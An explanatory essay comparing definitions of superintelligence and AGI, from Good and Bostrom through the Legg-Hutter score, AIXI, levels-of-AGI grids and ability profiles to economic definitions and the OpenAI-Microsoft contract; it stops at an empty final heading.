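# What Counts as Superintelligence: Competing Definitions and Their Effect on AI Research

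## Where the word comes from and what a definition must settle

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), means an artificial system far more capable than humans. Researchers accept this general definition but disagree about which abilities matter and which humans the system must outperform. Some also consider how the system produces its results or how quickly it learns new skills. The related term artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks, and it is ambiguous in the same ways.

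These differences can keep an argument going even when both sides agree on the facts. In 2023 a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest large language model (LLM). An LLM is a neural network that first learns to predict the next piece of text and then usually gets further training to carry out tasks. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the two sides in the dispute that followed largely agreed on what the model did. They disagreed on whether it counted as general intelligence, and more testing would not have settled that.

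### The first definitions

The definition that later writers most often quote as the starting point comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) called a machine "ultraintelligent" if it "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He used the definition to argue that, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, though a machine that surpassed people only at designing machines would be enough to start one. Good also guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would be based on "vast artificial neural circuitry", but he left that guess out of the definition, which covers only what the machine can do.

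The philosopher Nick Bostrom loosened Good's "all" a little. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. A machine with one odd weakness can therefore meet Bostrom's definition but not Good's. Bostrom left open how a superintelligence is implemented and whether it is conscious. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or a culture of brain tissue. He excluded organisations such as companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no single person can, but he did not regard them as intellects, and they do badly at much that a person finds easy, such as holding a real-time conversation.

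In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". This definition no longer mentions the best brains, and "humans" could mean typical ones or exceptional ones. The book also describes three forms such an intellect might take, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and does best on problems that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

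Bostrom's threshold for the collective form still excludes today's companies, although the form looks like a reversal of the 1998 article because a large company also consists of many smaller intellects. As Leo and Pablo word it in the online encyclopedia entry *Collective superintelligence*, the collective must vastly outstrip "any current cognitive system" across many very general domains, and those systems presumably include present-day organisations.

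The speed form raises a different difficulty, because whether a faster mind is more capable depends on whether the test is timed. A mind that worked exactly like an ordinary person's, but a thousand times faster, could solve only the problems that the person could solve given a thousand times as long. Bostrom answered that the forms differ in what they can do directly, but that each could eventually bring about the others, so all of them could do the same tasks in the long run.

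### Level and generality

How well a system performs and how many tasks it can perform are separate measurements. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any person but can do nothing else. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists such narrow systems as Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein more accurately than the most capable scientists. By contrast, GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI released in 2019, was trained only to predict text but could attempt translation, summaries and questions about a passage, though it did most of these worse than a competent person would.

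*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) turned the distinction into a grid of performance and generality. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) summarises the performance scale: a "competent" system outperforms more than half of people at a task, an "expert" one more than 90%, a "virtuoso" more than 99%, and a "superhuman" one everybody. On this grid, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is superhuman at Go but not competent at anything else. The language models of 2023 were general systems at the lowest performance level.

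A superintelligence has to score high on both dimensions of the grid, level and generality, and the definitions above contain a phrase for each. Good's definition sets the level with "far surpass" and the generality with "all." Bostrom's 2014 definition sets them with "greatly exceeds" and "virtually all domains."

A real system's performance varies from task to task, so an overall verdict needs a rule for combining the scores. An average lets brilliance at mathematics make up for incompetence at something else. The Legg-Hutter score, a formal measure explained in the next section, is an average. A definition that requires a system to excel in "virtually all domains" does not allow this trade-off, because the verdict depends on the areas where the system is weakest.

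### Where AGI stops and superintelligence starts

The boundary between AGI and ASI has never been firm. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who applied it to systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Under that definition, a superhuman system could already count as AGI. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, independently coined the same term in 2001.

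*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by a Google DeepMind group that includes Legg, is the most explicit attempt to distinguish AGI from ASI. It defines an AGI as a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. An ASI outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity, and the paper names AlphaFold and AlphaGo as systems that don't qualify. To give a sense of scale, the group imagines tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as work in a whole specialised research field, spending ten years on a single problem. An ASI would reliably do better, and in perhaps a tenth of the time.

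The imaginary experts have to work with the technology of 2010. People become more capable as their tools improve, and if the definition let them use any tool, they could in principle match an ASI by first building one. Genewein and colleagues also consider a stricter test, under which a system is an ASI once adding a large group of people to it makes no difference to the result. They set this test aside, partly because it might be far harder to meet and partly because people would still have to decide which outputs are worth having.

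Writers use different labels for systems whose abilities fall in the wide gap between the median person and the research field. Genewein and colleagues say a system that only matches the top human expert in every intellectual field would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their two definitions. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* calls such a system "full" AGI, while noting that no human has this kind of intelligence, and reserves "superintelligence" for systems that outperform the collective expertise of humanity. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* makes a similar distinction between a "superhuman" AI, which is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals, and a "superintelligent" one, which groups of people can't compete with either. The AI researcher Richard Ngo set a higher threshold, requiring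 a system to do better than all of humanity could if people coordinated globally without help from other advanced AI. Two people who disagree about whether superintelligence is near may therefore have the same forecast but different thresholds.

### What a world model is

The definitions so far concern results. Another line of thought starts from what goes on inside an intelligent system. Its central idea is the world model, an internal representation that lets a system predict what will happen next, including the effects of its own actions. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* gives an everyday example. You know, without having to try it, not to step in front of a moving train, because something in your head predicts where you and the train would be.

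The idea goes back to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that an organism has in its head a "small-scale model" of its surroundings and possible actions, which it can use to try out alternatives before committing to one. His main example was an engineer designing a bridge. The engineer translates the bridge into symbols such as numbers, reasons from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into a claim about the bridge, such as that it will bear a train. The answer resembles what the engineer would have learned by building the bridge and sending a train across, but costs far less to get.

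A model, in Craik's sense, must share the structure of the real thing in the respects that matter for the task, but it need not look like it. Lord Kelvin's tide-predicting machine, a set of pulleys on levers, looks nothing like the sea, yet it combines oscillations in the way the tide does and so gives the water level at any moment. Craik added that every such model is an analogy and must break down somewhere. Having a world model is therefore a matter of degree, since a system can model some aspects of a situation well and others badly or not at all.

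Researchers have since broadened the term in several ways. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) collects usages from psychology, neuroscience and AI, including the "place cells" that help a rat navigate. The common theme it identifies is a mapping from neural activity to some aspect of the real world. This is a weaker requirement than Craik's, because a record of the rat's current position would meet it. Craik's model must also run forward and show what would happen if the rat turned left.

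AI researchers took up the idea of world models early. Quanta Magazine describes SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s that answered questions about toy blocks on a table by consulting a hand-built model of them. Such models did not scale to messier settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, arguing that "the world is its own best model". Neural networks, which can learn a model instead of having one written for them, revived interest in the idea. When Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, presented world models as a key to progress, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell was unimpressed. He told Brodsky, in *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, that "AI has been using world models since the 1950s" and that several subfields depend on them entirely.

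Russell's remark means that a world model alone cannot make a system superintelligent. A chess program has a perfect model of its small world, since it can work out exactly what position any move will produce, but it can only play chess. Russell also pointed out that a simple, uniform model makes planning hopeless in a larger world. Nobody could plan a holiday as a sequence of 800 million muscle activations, so people use many models at different levels of detail, from "fly to Rome" down to the movement of a finger. Anyone who includes a world model in a definition of superintelligence therefore has to specify what it must cover, and how well.

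### What a definition has to settle

Every definition specifies, sometimes only implicitly, which tasks count, whom the system has to beat, and what kind of evidence decides the matter. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing definitions of AGI by the tasks they cover. Some cover all tasks, some all important tasks, some all tasks humans can do, and some only the important tasks humans can do. The human standard varies at least as much. *A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult, while Burnell and colleagues would test a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.

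| Definition | Tasks | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Good, ultraintelligent machine | All intellectual activities | Any person, however clever |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Practically every field | The best human brains |
| Bostrom's 2014 book | Virtually all domains of interest | Humans, not further specified |
| *A Definition of AGI* | The range of human cognitive abilities | A well-educated adult |
| Genewein and colleagues, AGI | Most cognitive tasks | The median human |
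| Genewein and colleagues, ASI | Virtually all tasks and domains of human activity | Large, well-coordinated groups of experts |

Every definition in the table is a capability definition, which means it is based only on what a system can do. Many authors choose this deliberately. *Levels of AGI* includes a focus on capabilities rather than mechanisms as one of its principles, and Burnell and colleagues say they do this to avoid prescribing any particular way of building a system. A mechanism definition requires the system to have certain internal workings, such as a world model. A learning definition is based on how fast a system acquires new abilities.

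A program could play a game flawlessly if its makers stored the right move for every position. It would score as high as possible under a capability definition, but it would fail a mechanism definition that requires a model of the game, because it has none. It would also fail a learning definition, because if the rules changed, it could not play well until somebody filled in a new table.

In 2020, Ngo drew a related contrast between two ways of building capable AI. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system separately for each job. He compared this to electricity, a general technology that engineers still have to adapt to every use. In the generalisation-based approach, a system uses what it learned elsewhere to handle new tasks with little or no specific training. His examples were GPT-2 and people, who can do modern jobs even though almost nothing they learned in the ancestral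 environment or in childhood resembles them. Ngo treated the two approaches as ends of a spectrum. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned by playing against itself and then faced opponents with other styles, which could count as the same task or a new one.

A capability definition based on a fixed list of tasks does not distinguish between the two approaches, while a learning definition is meant to. But the difference between the definitions may shrink as the list grows. Ngo expected task-based training to achieve a lot wherever data is plentiful, perhaps including much of medicine, law and mathematics. He doubted that it would produce a good chief executive, because a chief executive's decisions depend on the whole situation of a company and the world around it, and there are too few chief executives to provide millions of training examples. If he is right, no system could pass a broad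 enough capability test without generalising well, so the test would measure learning indirectly. If enough separate training can cover even jobs like that one, the two kinds of definition remain distinct.

The world-model view and the general-ability view compete less directly than they seem to, because they partly concern different questions. The general-ability view concerns what a superintelligence must be able to do, while the world-model view mostly concerns what a system would need inside it to do those things. One system could satisfy both. The views conflict only if the definition itself requires a world model, which would exclude a machine that outperformed every expert by some other means.

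Few people go that far. More often, they consider a world model a necessary ingredient or the most promising route. Quanta Magazine reports that LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all consider world models essential to building truly smart AI. Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, make the weaker claim that world models are "a useful mechanism for planning". Hassabis describes AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". He defines the goal by ability and expects a world model to be part of whatever reaches it.

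## Superintelligence as general cognitive ability

On the general-ability view, a superintelligence is a system that outperforms people at nearly every kind of thinking, by whatever means. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, gave the best argument for leaving the means out of the definition. If an inner quality that a critic considers essential to superintelligence, such as understanding or imagination, helps a system succeed at something, a broad enough measure of success will register it, and the definition need not mention it. If the quality never affects what the system does, a machine without it would be just as powerful.

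Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a convincing conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table. John Searle imagined a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. Both philosophers meant to show that good behaviour does not prove intelligence. In response, Legg and Hutter granted that Block's machine was logically possible, though far too large to build, and called their own approach "unabashedly functional". They would call a lookup table intelligent if it really could solve a huge range of problems in a wide variety of settings.

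Morris and colleagues add practical reasons. Scientists have no agreed way to tell whether a machine is conscious, so a definition that required consciousness would be unusable. Definitions modelled on the brain also look doubtful, because the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's LLMs, succeeded without learning the way people do. They allow that research into the inner workings of networks may one day make it possible to measure mechanisms.

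The phrase "broad enough" is a weak point in the argument. Any real test has a limited number of tasks, and a machine can pass it using methods that fail on everything else. Legg and Hutter objected to giving computers IQ tests for this reason. A program could combine separate tricks for number sequences, shapes and analogies and earn a respectable IQ, yet be nearly useless at anything else. Testers can safely assume that a person doesn't work this way. The general-ability view therefore depends on how wide a range of tasks the measure covers, and Legg and Hutter tried to cover the full range.

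### The Legg-Hutter score

Legg and Hutter collected informal definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. In their first example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one every time. If they are biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess.

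The formula for an agent's score is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. The Σ sums over every computable environment, meaning every environment whose behaviour, including any element of chance, a computer program could describe. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it in a loop, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

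Some weighting is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many environments and they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Almost everyone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58. IQ tests mark 58 as wrong, so they already treat a preference for simplicity as part of intelligence. The unequal weights also mean that the No Free Lunch theorem does not apply to the score, since the theorem concerns averages that count all problems equally. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Anyone who rejects it would still have to choose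 other weights and defend them.

Simplicity and ease are different properties of an environment, since a very complicated environment could still give the full reward whatever the agent did.

Suppose that only three environments existed, with shortest programs of one, two and three bits:

| | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Environment 2 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
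| Environment 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Weighted total | | 0.625 | 0.6125 |

Agent A is perfect in the simplest environment and useless in the most complex one, while B does fairly well everywhere. A's total is slightly higher. But the length of a program depends on the programming language, which Legg and Hutter fix by choosing a reference machine, a particular universal computer that runs all the programs. On another machine, environment 3 might have the one-bit program and environment 1 the three-bit program. A's total would then fall to 0.25 while B's stayed at 0.6125, so B would rank higher even though neither agent had changed.

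This effect has a mathematical limit. Any universal computer can simulate any other using a fixed translation program, so switching machines changes every K by at most a constant number of bits. But changes within that limit can still alter the ranking, as they did in the example, where no program's length changed by more than two bits and no weight by more than a factor of four.

The score gives sensible rankings in cruder comparisons. Deep Blue scores very low because chess is a single environment with a small weight. A simple program that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed would score higher, because it can exploit basic regularities in almost any environment. Programs score higher still if they have longer memories or plan further ahead. The score also depends on how quickly an agent learns, because the agent starts without knowing which environment it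 is in. This definition, the most general of the capability definitions, therefore partly overlaps with definitions based on learning.

### The ideal agent

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. Hutter defined AIXI first, and the score grew out of that work. AIXI treats every computable environment μ as a hypothesis about where it is and gives each one an initial weight of 2^(−K(μ)). After each observation, it uses Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, to raise the weights of the environments that predicted the observation well and lower the others. For every possible course of action, it works out how each environment would respond and averages the total rewards by weight. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

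Suppose AIXI is considering the three environments above, has one move left, and has just made an observation that rules out the first. If the other two predicted that observation equally well, their weights of 1/4 and 1/8 become probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Pressing the left button gives a reward of 1 in environment 2 and 0 in environment 3, and pressing the right button does the reverse. The expected reward is 2/3 for left and 1/3 for right, so AIXI presses left.

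AIXI's weighted mixture of environments is a world model in Craik's sense, because it predicts the results of actions the agent has not yet taken. Genewein and colleagues also call it a world model. The ideal agent under this definition therefore consists of a world model and a planner, even though the definition does not specify a mechanism.

That is true of the ideal agent, but other agents can score well without resembling it. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a lookup table of AIXI's actions over a long enough opening stretch would score almost as well as AIXI, because rewards in the distant future count for very little in their version of the score. Such a table works like Block's machine, and Legg and Hutter's definition would count it as intelligent. Realistic agents have no room for such a table, and researchers have proved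 separate theorems about whether those agents must contain world models.

Genewein and colleagues also see a connection between AIXI and LLMs. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, and they regard training on internet-scale text as a rough, resource-limited approximation of AIXI's universal prediction. Following AIXI's design would then mean adding explicit search and planning. They take this as some support for the idea that current methods could reach superintelligence, but they call the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". Today's models still have trouble with continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning.

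### How much depends on the reference machine

AIXI gets the highest average reward across environments, but only when the average uses the weights set by its own reference machine. It doesn't get the highest reward in every environment. Leike and Hutter showed how badly AIXI can perform when those weights are bad.

For any computable policy, however stupid, there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. A reference machine can be chosen that gives this environment a very short program. An AIXI that uses this machine starts out nearly certain that departing from the policy leads to what Leike and Hutter call hell, so it follows the policy unless it already expects almost no reward from doing so. Experience never corrects this belief, because the hell hypothesis predicts exactly what AIXI sees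 while it follows the policy and so loses no weight. Measured on an ordinary machine, this AIXI can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score.

One can also keep AIXI the same and change the measure so that AIXI scores badly. One way is to choose a machine that puts 99.9% of the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while the best agent scores at least 0.999. On a suitably chosen machine, even a policy of doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

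Leike and Hutter themselves call the machines in their proofs unnatural. Legg and Hutter had already admitted that rankings can change with the machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided the machines were simple. Agent B shows why that is plausible, since an agent that performs about equally well in every environment gets a similar score however the environments are weighted. But no agent can do equally well everywhere. For each environment in which going left first leads to heaven, there is a mirror image in which it leads to hell, and the agent has to make its first move before it can learn which one it is in.

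Nobody has found a principled way to pick out the natural machines, which would answer the objection. Markus Müller tried to rank universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation has no stable solution. Leike and Hutter considered allowing only machines with a short translation to and from some standard machine, but noted that the standard machine would still have to be chosen. The score is therefore more trustworthy when the difference between two systems is large, as between a general learner and Deep Blue, than when it is small.

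It is also unclear how people would score on this measure. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses, and Legg and Hutter wondered whether a person would score much higher than some existing learning algorithms across all computable environments. If not, a machine could be superhuman by this measure and still be no help with anything people care about. Genewein and colleagues discuss restricting the sum to tasks of current and future human interest. Excluding all other tasks would void many of AIXI's guarantees. The less drastic option is to give the other tasks less weight, for instance through the choice of reference machine. This would make use of the measure's dependence on that machine, but it would also build human judgement into a measure whose appeal was that it had none.

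### Turning the score into a test

No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can calculate an exact Legg-Hutter score or build AIXI. Legg and Hutter defend their definition by comparing it to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind, which no finite set of checks can establish. If they instead defined it as one that passes a particular set of checks, somebody could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all, and it would count as random. Legg and Hutter argue that it is better to keep the clean definition and improve the checks.

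The test Legg and Hutter have in mind would generate programs at random, run the agent in the environment each one describes, and weight the results by program length. Kolmogorov complexity (K) has computable substitutes, such as Leonid Levin's, which takes account of a program's running time as well as its length. José Hernández-Orallo used Levin's measure in the C-Test, which consists of letter sequences like those in IQ tests, and the results for human test-takers looked reasonable. The sequence a, d, g, j (the next letter is m) has a complexity of 9. A harder one, c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d (the next letter is d), has a complexity of 14. The C-Test uses only sequences whose best answer is much simpler than any rival, which makes the results less sensitive to the reference machine. Legg and Hutter's main objection is that the test-taker only watches and predicts, without having to act.

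In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) set out to estimate the full score and warned that building a practical test from it "is not straightforward". Researchers must also decide what to test. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so according to Genewein and colleagues its proper counterpart is an LLM's architecture together with its training procedure. A finished model, already trained on much of the internet, should be compared with an AIXI that has been given the same data.

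Incomputability is a weaker objection than it sounds, because it rules out exact scores but still allows estimates. A more serious objection is that estimates rely on finite samples. A machine with the right set of tricks may do well on the sample, which is the problem the infinite sum was supposed to remove.

### Levels measured against people

Most researchers who define superintelligence by ability compare machines with people instead of using a formula. In Morris and colleagues' grid of performance and generality, ASI occupies the top cell because it outperforms 100% of humans at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The percentiles for lower levels refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the levels harder to reach than they look. A system rated "competent" at translation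 has to do at least as well as half of the people who can translate, a group that excludes most of the population.

A general system is placed at a level if it reaches that level on most tasks, though it may perform well above it on some. The chatbots of 2023, for example, wrote short essays and simple code at the competent level but were rated only "emerging AGI" overall. "Levels of AGI" also makes the ability to learn new skills a prerequisite for generality, on the grounds that no developer can prepare a system for every possible use in advance. Like the Legg-Hutter score, the grid rates systems by their capabilities, including the ability to learn.

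Morris and colleagues suggest that an ASI, their top level, might do things that no human can do, such as communicating with animals or decoding thoughts from brain signals. Even a system that did such a thing rather badly would outperform everybody at it, because every person would score zero. Percentiles don't measure how far a system exceeds people, which is a drawback in a definition of superintelligence.

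The grid's biggest omission is a list of tasks. Morris and colleagues deliberately proposed no benchmark. They were also reluctant to say what share of the tasks a system must pass, but expected it to be very high and probably below 100%, since individual people aren't consistent across all tasks either. They say that finding tasks people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system hasn't reached a level, but without a percentage it is hard to know how many such tasks are needed. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, have since tried to give the levels a firmer empirical basis with a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

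Others have objected that the grid has only two columns, narrow and general. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) give generality its own levels, one of which requires an agent to operate across most human cognitive domains. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) treats this as a criticism of the older scheme. The criticism seems fair, because many systems are more general than a chess program but less general than a person.

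Genewein and colleagues take from the Legg-Hutter score the idea that intelligence is a continuum, with AIXI at the far end. They place AGI and ASI at two rough points on it. Their AGI is at the level of the median person, and their ASI is better than tens of thousands of experts working for ten years with the technology of 2010. They say they don't need precise thresholds because their argument only requires a large gap between the two. They compare ASI with a large group partly because it may itself consist of millions of copies of one system working in parallel.

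Fixing the experts' technology at 2010 keeps the human standard constant. Legg and Hutter had rejected IQ-style scoring for machines for a similar reason. An IQ score gives someone's position relative to a population, and the population of machines changes with every technical advance. But the fixed date also makes the comparison impossible to run, because it would require an entire research field whose members knew nothing learned since 2010. The closest evidence would be the record of what fields of that size achieved in the 2010s, but their tools kept improving throughout the decade.

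A fixed human baseline is also wrong for some purposes. Morris and colleagues left open whether the people in a comparison may use tools, including AI tools, and suggested that the answer could depend on the task. To decide whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, one should compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is who would otherwise be driving. It makes sense to fix the baseline when measuring how capable a system has become over the years, but to let it move when judging whether the system is better than what people would use instead.

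### Uneven abilities

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, comes closer to a usable list of tasks. It takes its abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from over a century of statistical work on which mental abilities go together in people. There are ten of them, worth ten points each, and 100 points means that a system matches a well-educated adult. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4, a model from 2023, a total of 27, and GPT-5, which was then new, 57:

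| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

Many of the tasks are easy for people. Neither model earned a point for long-term storage, which was tested with tasks such as recalling yesterday's conversation and repeating a shopping list from earlier in the day. GPT-5 also scored zero on adaptation, a part of on-the-spot reasoning that requires working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on each attempt. Both models are old and their scores are out of date, but the storage problem extended beyond GPT-5, since Genewein and colleagues still listed continual learning among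 the weaknesses of AI models in 2026.

Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer the worry about bundles of tricks. Their definition specifies narrow abilities, which testers can probe with the best tests available at the time, rather than a fixed set of questions that developers could train for. They also test the abilities separately so that a system can't use one to make up for the lack of another. However, the total is a plain sum, and only the pass mark of 100 stops strength in mathematics from offsetting a lack of memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* concludes that the systems in the 2025 study were not AGI, because the definition requires parity across the whole profile. It also notes that the choice of weights needs explaining, since the psychological theory was not designed to judge AI. A score of 57 doesn't mean that 57% of the work is done, because the missing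 points may be the hardest to get.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) penalizes lopsided profiles. Its scale also has ten parts, but it combines them with a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them. With equal weights, a system that scores 0.9 on one ability and 0.1 on another has an ordinary average of 0.5 and a geometric mean of 0.3. A single zero makes the whole result zero, so GPT-5 would get 0 instead of 57 if this rule were applied to the table above. The sum shows how much ability a system has in total, while the geometric mean shows how far its weakest abilities hold it back. One of Chojecki's ten parts measures the accuracy of a system's world model.

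Genewein and colleagues accept that a system won't qualify as AGI or superintelligence until its last weaknesses are fixed. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks by the time it reaches the human median on the rest. The same should hold for superintelligence, so a system could transform several sciences and still not qualify because of an unrelated weakness.

The ten-part profile can't measure that kind of excellence, because each ability is capped at ten points. In 2025, GPT-5 earned all ten points in mathematics for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. Genewein and colleagues report that in 2026 AI produced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. A system capable of that would also score ten. Hendrycks and colleagues set out to measure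 human-level AI, so the cap isn't a flaw in their work, but a definition of superintelligence can't simply borrow their scale. They also left out specialised, economically valuable know-how, because a well-educated adult need not have it.

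## Superintelligence as outperforming people at valuable work

Another family of definitions rates machines by the jobs they can do. Specialised know-how, which Hendrycks and colleagues left out of their scale, is central to these economic definitions. They also measure capability, but they weight each task by what people will pay to have it done. By contrast, Legg and Hutter gave the most weight to simple environments, and Hendrycks and colleagues weighted ten mental abilities equally.

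### From the employment test to the OpenAI Charter

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. Machines pass Nilsson's test if they can do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and he proposed measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs they can do acceptably. The sample jobs in his lecture slides include convention planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) ranks the test as more demanding than asking a robot to enrol at a university, attend classes and earn a degree.

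Nilsson argued for passing the test with general-purpose systems that could be taught a job, much as a new employee is, rather than with a separate machine for every job. But several thousand special-purpose machines could also pass his test together.

The best-known version of the idea is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than Nilsson's test because the systems have to beat people and not just do acceptable work, but looser because "most" allows for jobs that machines can't do. The word "autonomous" excludes a tool that makes a worker twice as productive but still needs the worker.

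OpenAI hasn't kept to a single definition. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", which is closer to the general-ability view. AGI was less prominent in the principles the company published in April 2026 than in the Charter, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). Yet OpenAI still used the Charter definition in September 2026, when it said that its new model probably marked the onset of AGI, as Franzen (2026) reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*.

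Defining AGI by work has three attractions. People can inspect the results of work, such as a contract, a repaired program or a clean room, without a theory of the mind. Employers can lose money on bad work, so they have a reason to notice it, which makes a job harder to fake than an exam. The effects most people would notice first, on wages, prices and employment, also depend on what machines can do at work. *Beyond the Turing Test* makes this case by replacing the question of whether AI can think with whether it can "hold down a job".

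A job also tests abilities that are hard to list. A receptionist has to remember yesterday's caller, guess what a vague request means and know when to fetch somebody. A machine without long-term memory would fail at this job even if the definition never mentioned memory. This is Legg and Hutter's argument for measuring success instead of inner qualities, applied to tasks people already care about.

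### The Microsoft contract

For a time, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside investor, stood to lose rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies set the threshold for AGI at systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit, the most that OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to receive.

Microsoft and OpenAI added independent verification of AGI to their agreement in October 2025, as Ticong (2025) reported in *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. According to Lockwood's notes on the terms, Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until an expert panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

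In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition had not changed. Two months later they agreed on terms that made it largely irrelevant. Under these terms, quoted in Willison (2026), OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", while Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Willison takes the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI clause is dead, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that it is gone. The new terms use fixed dates, whereas the companies had earlier relied on a sum of money and then a panel of experts.

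### From most jobs to superintelligence

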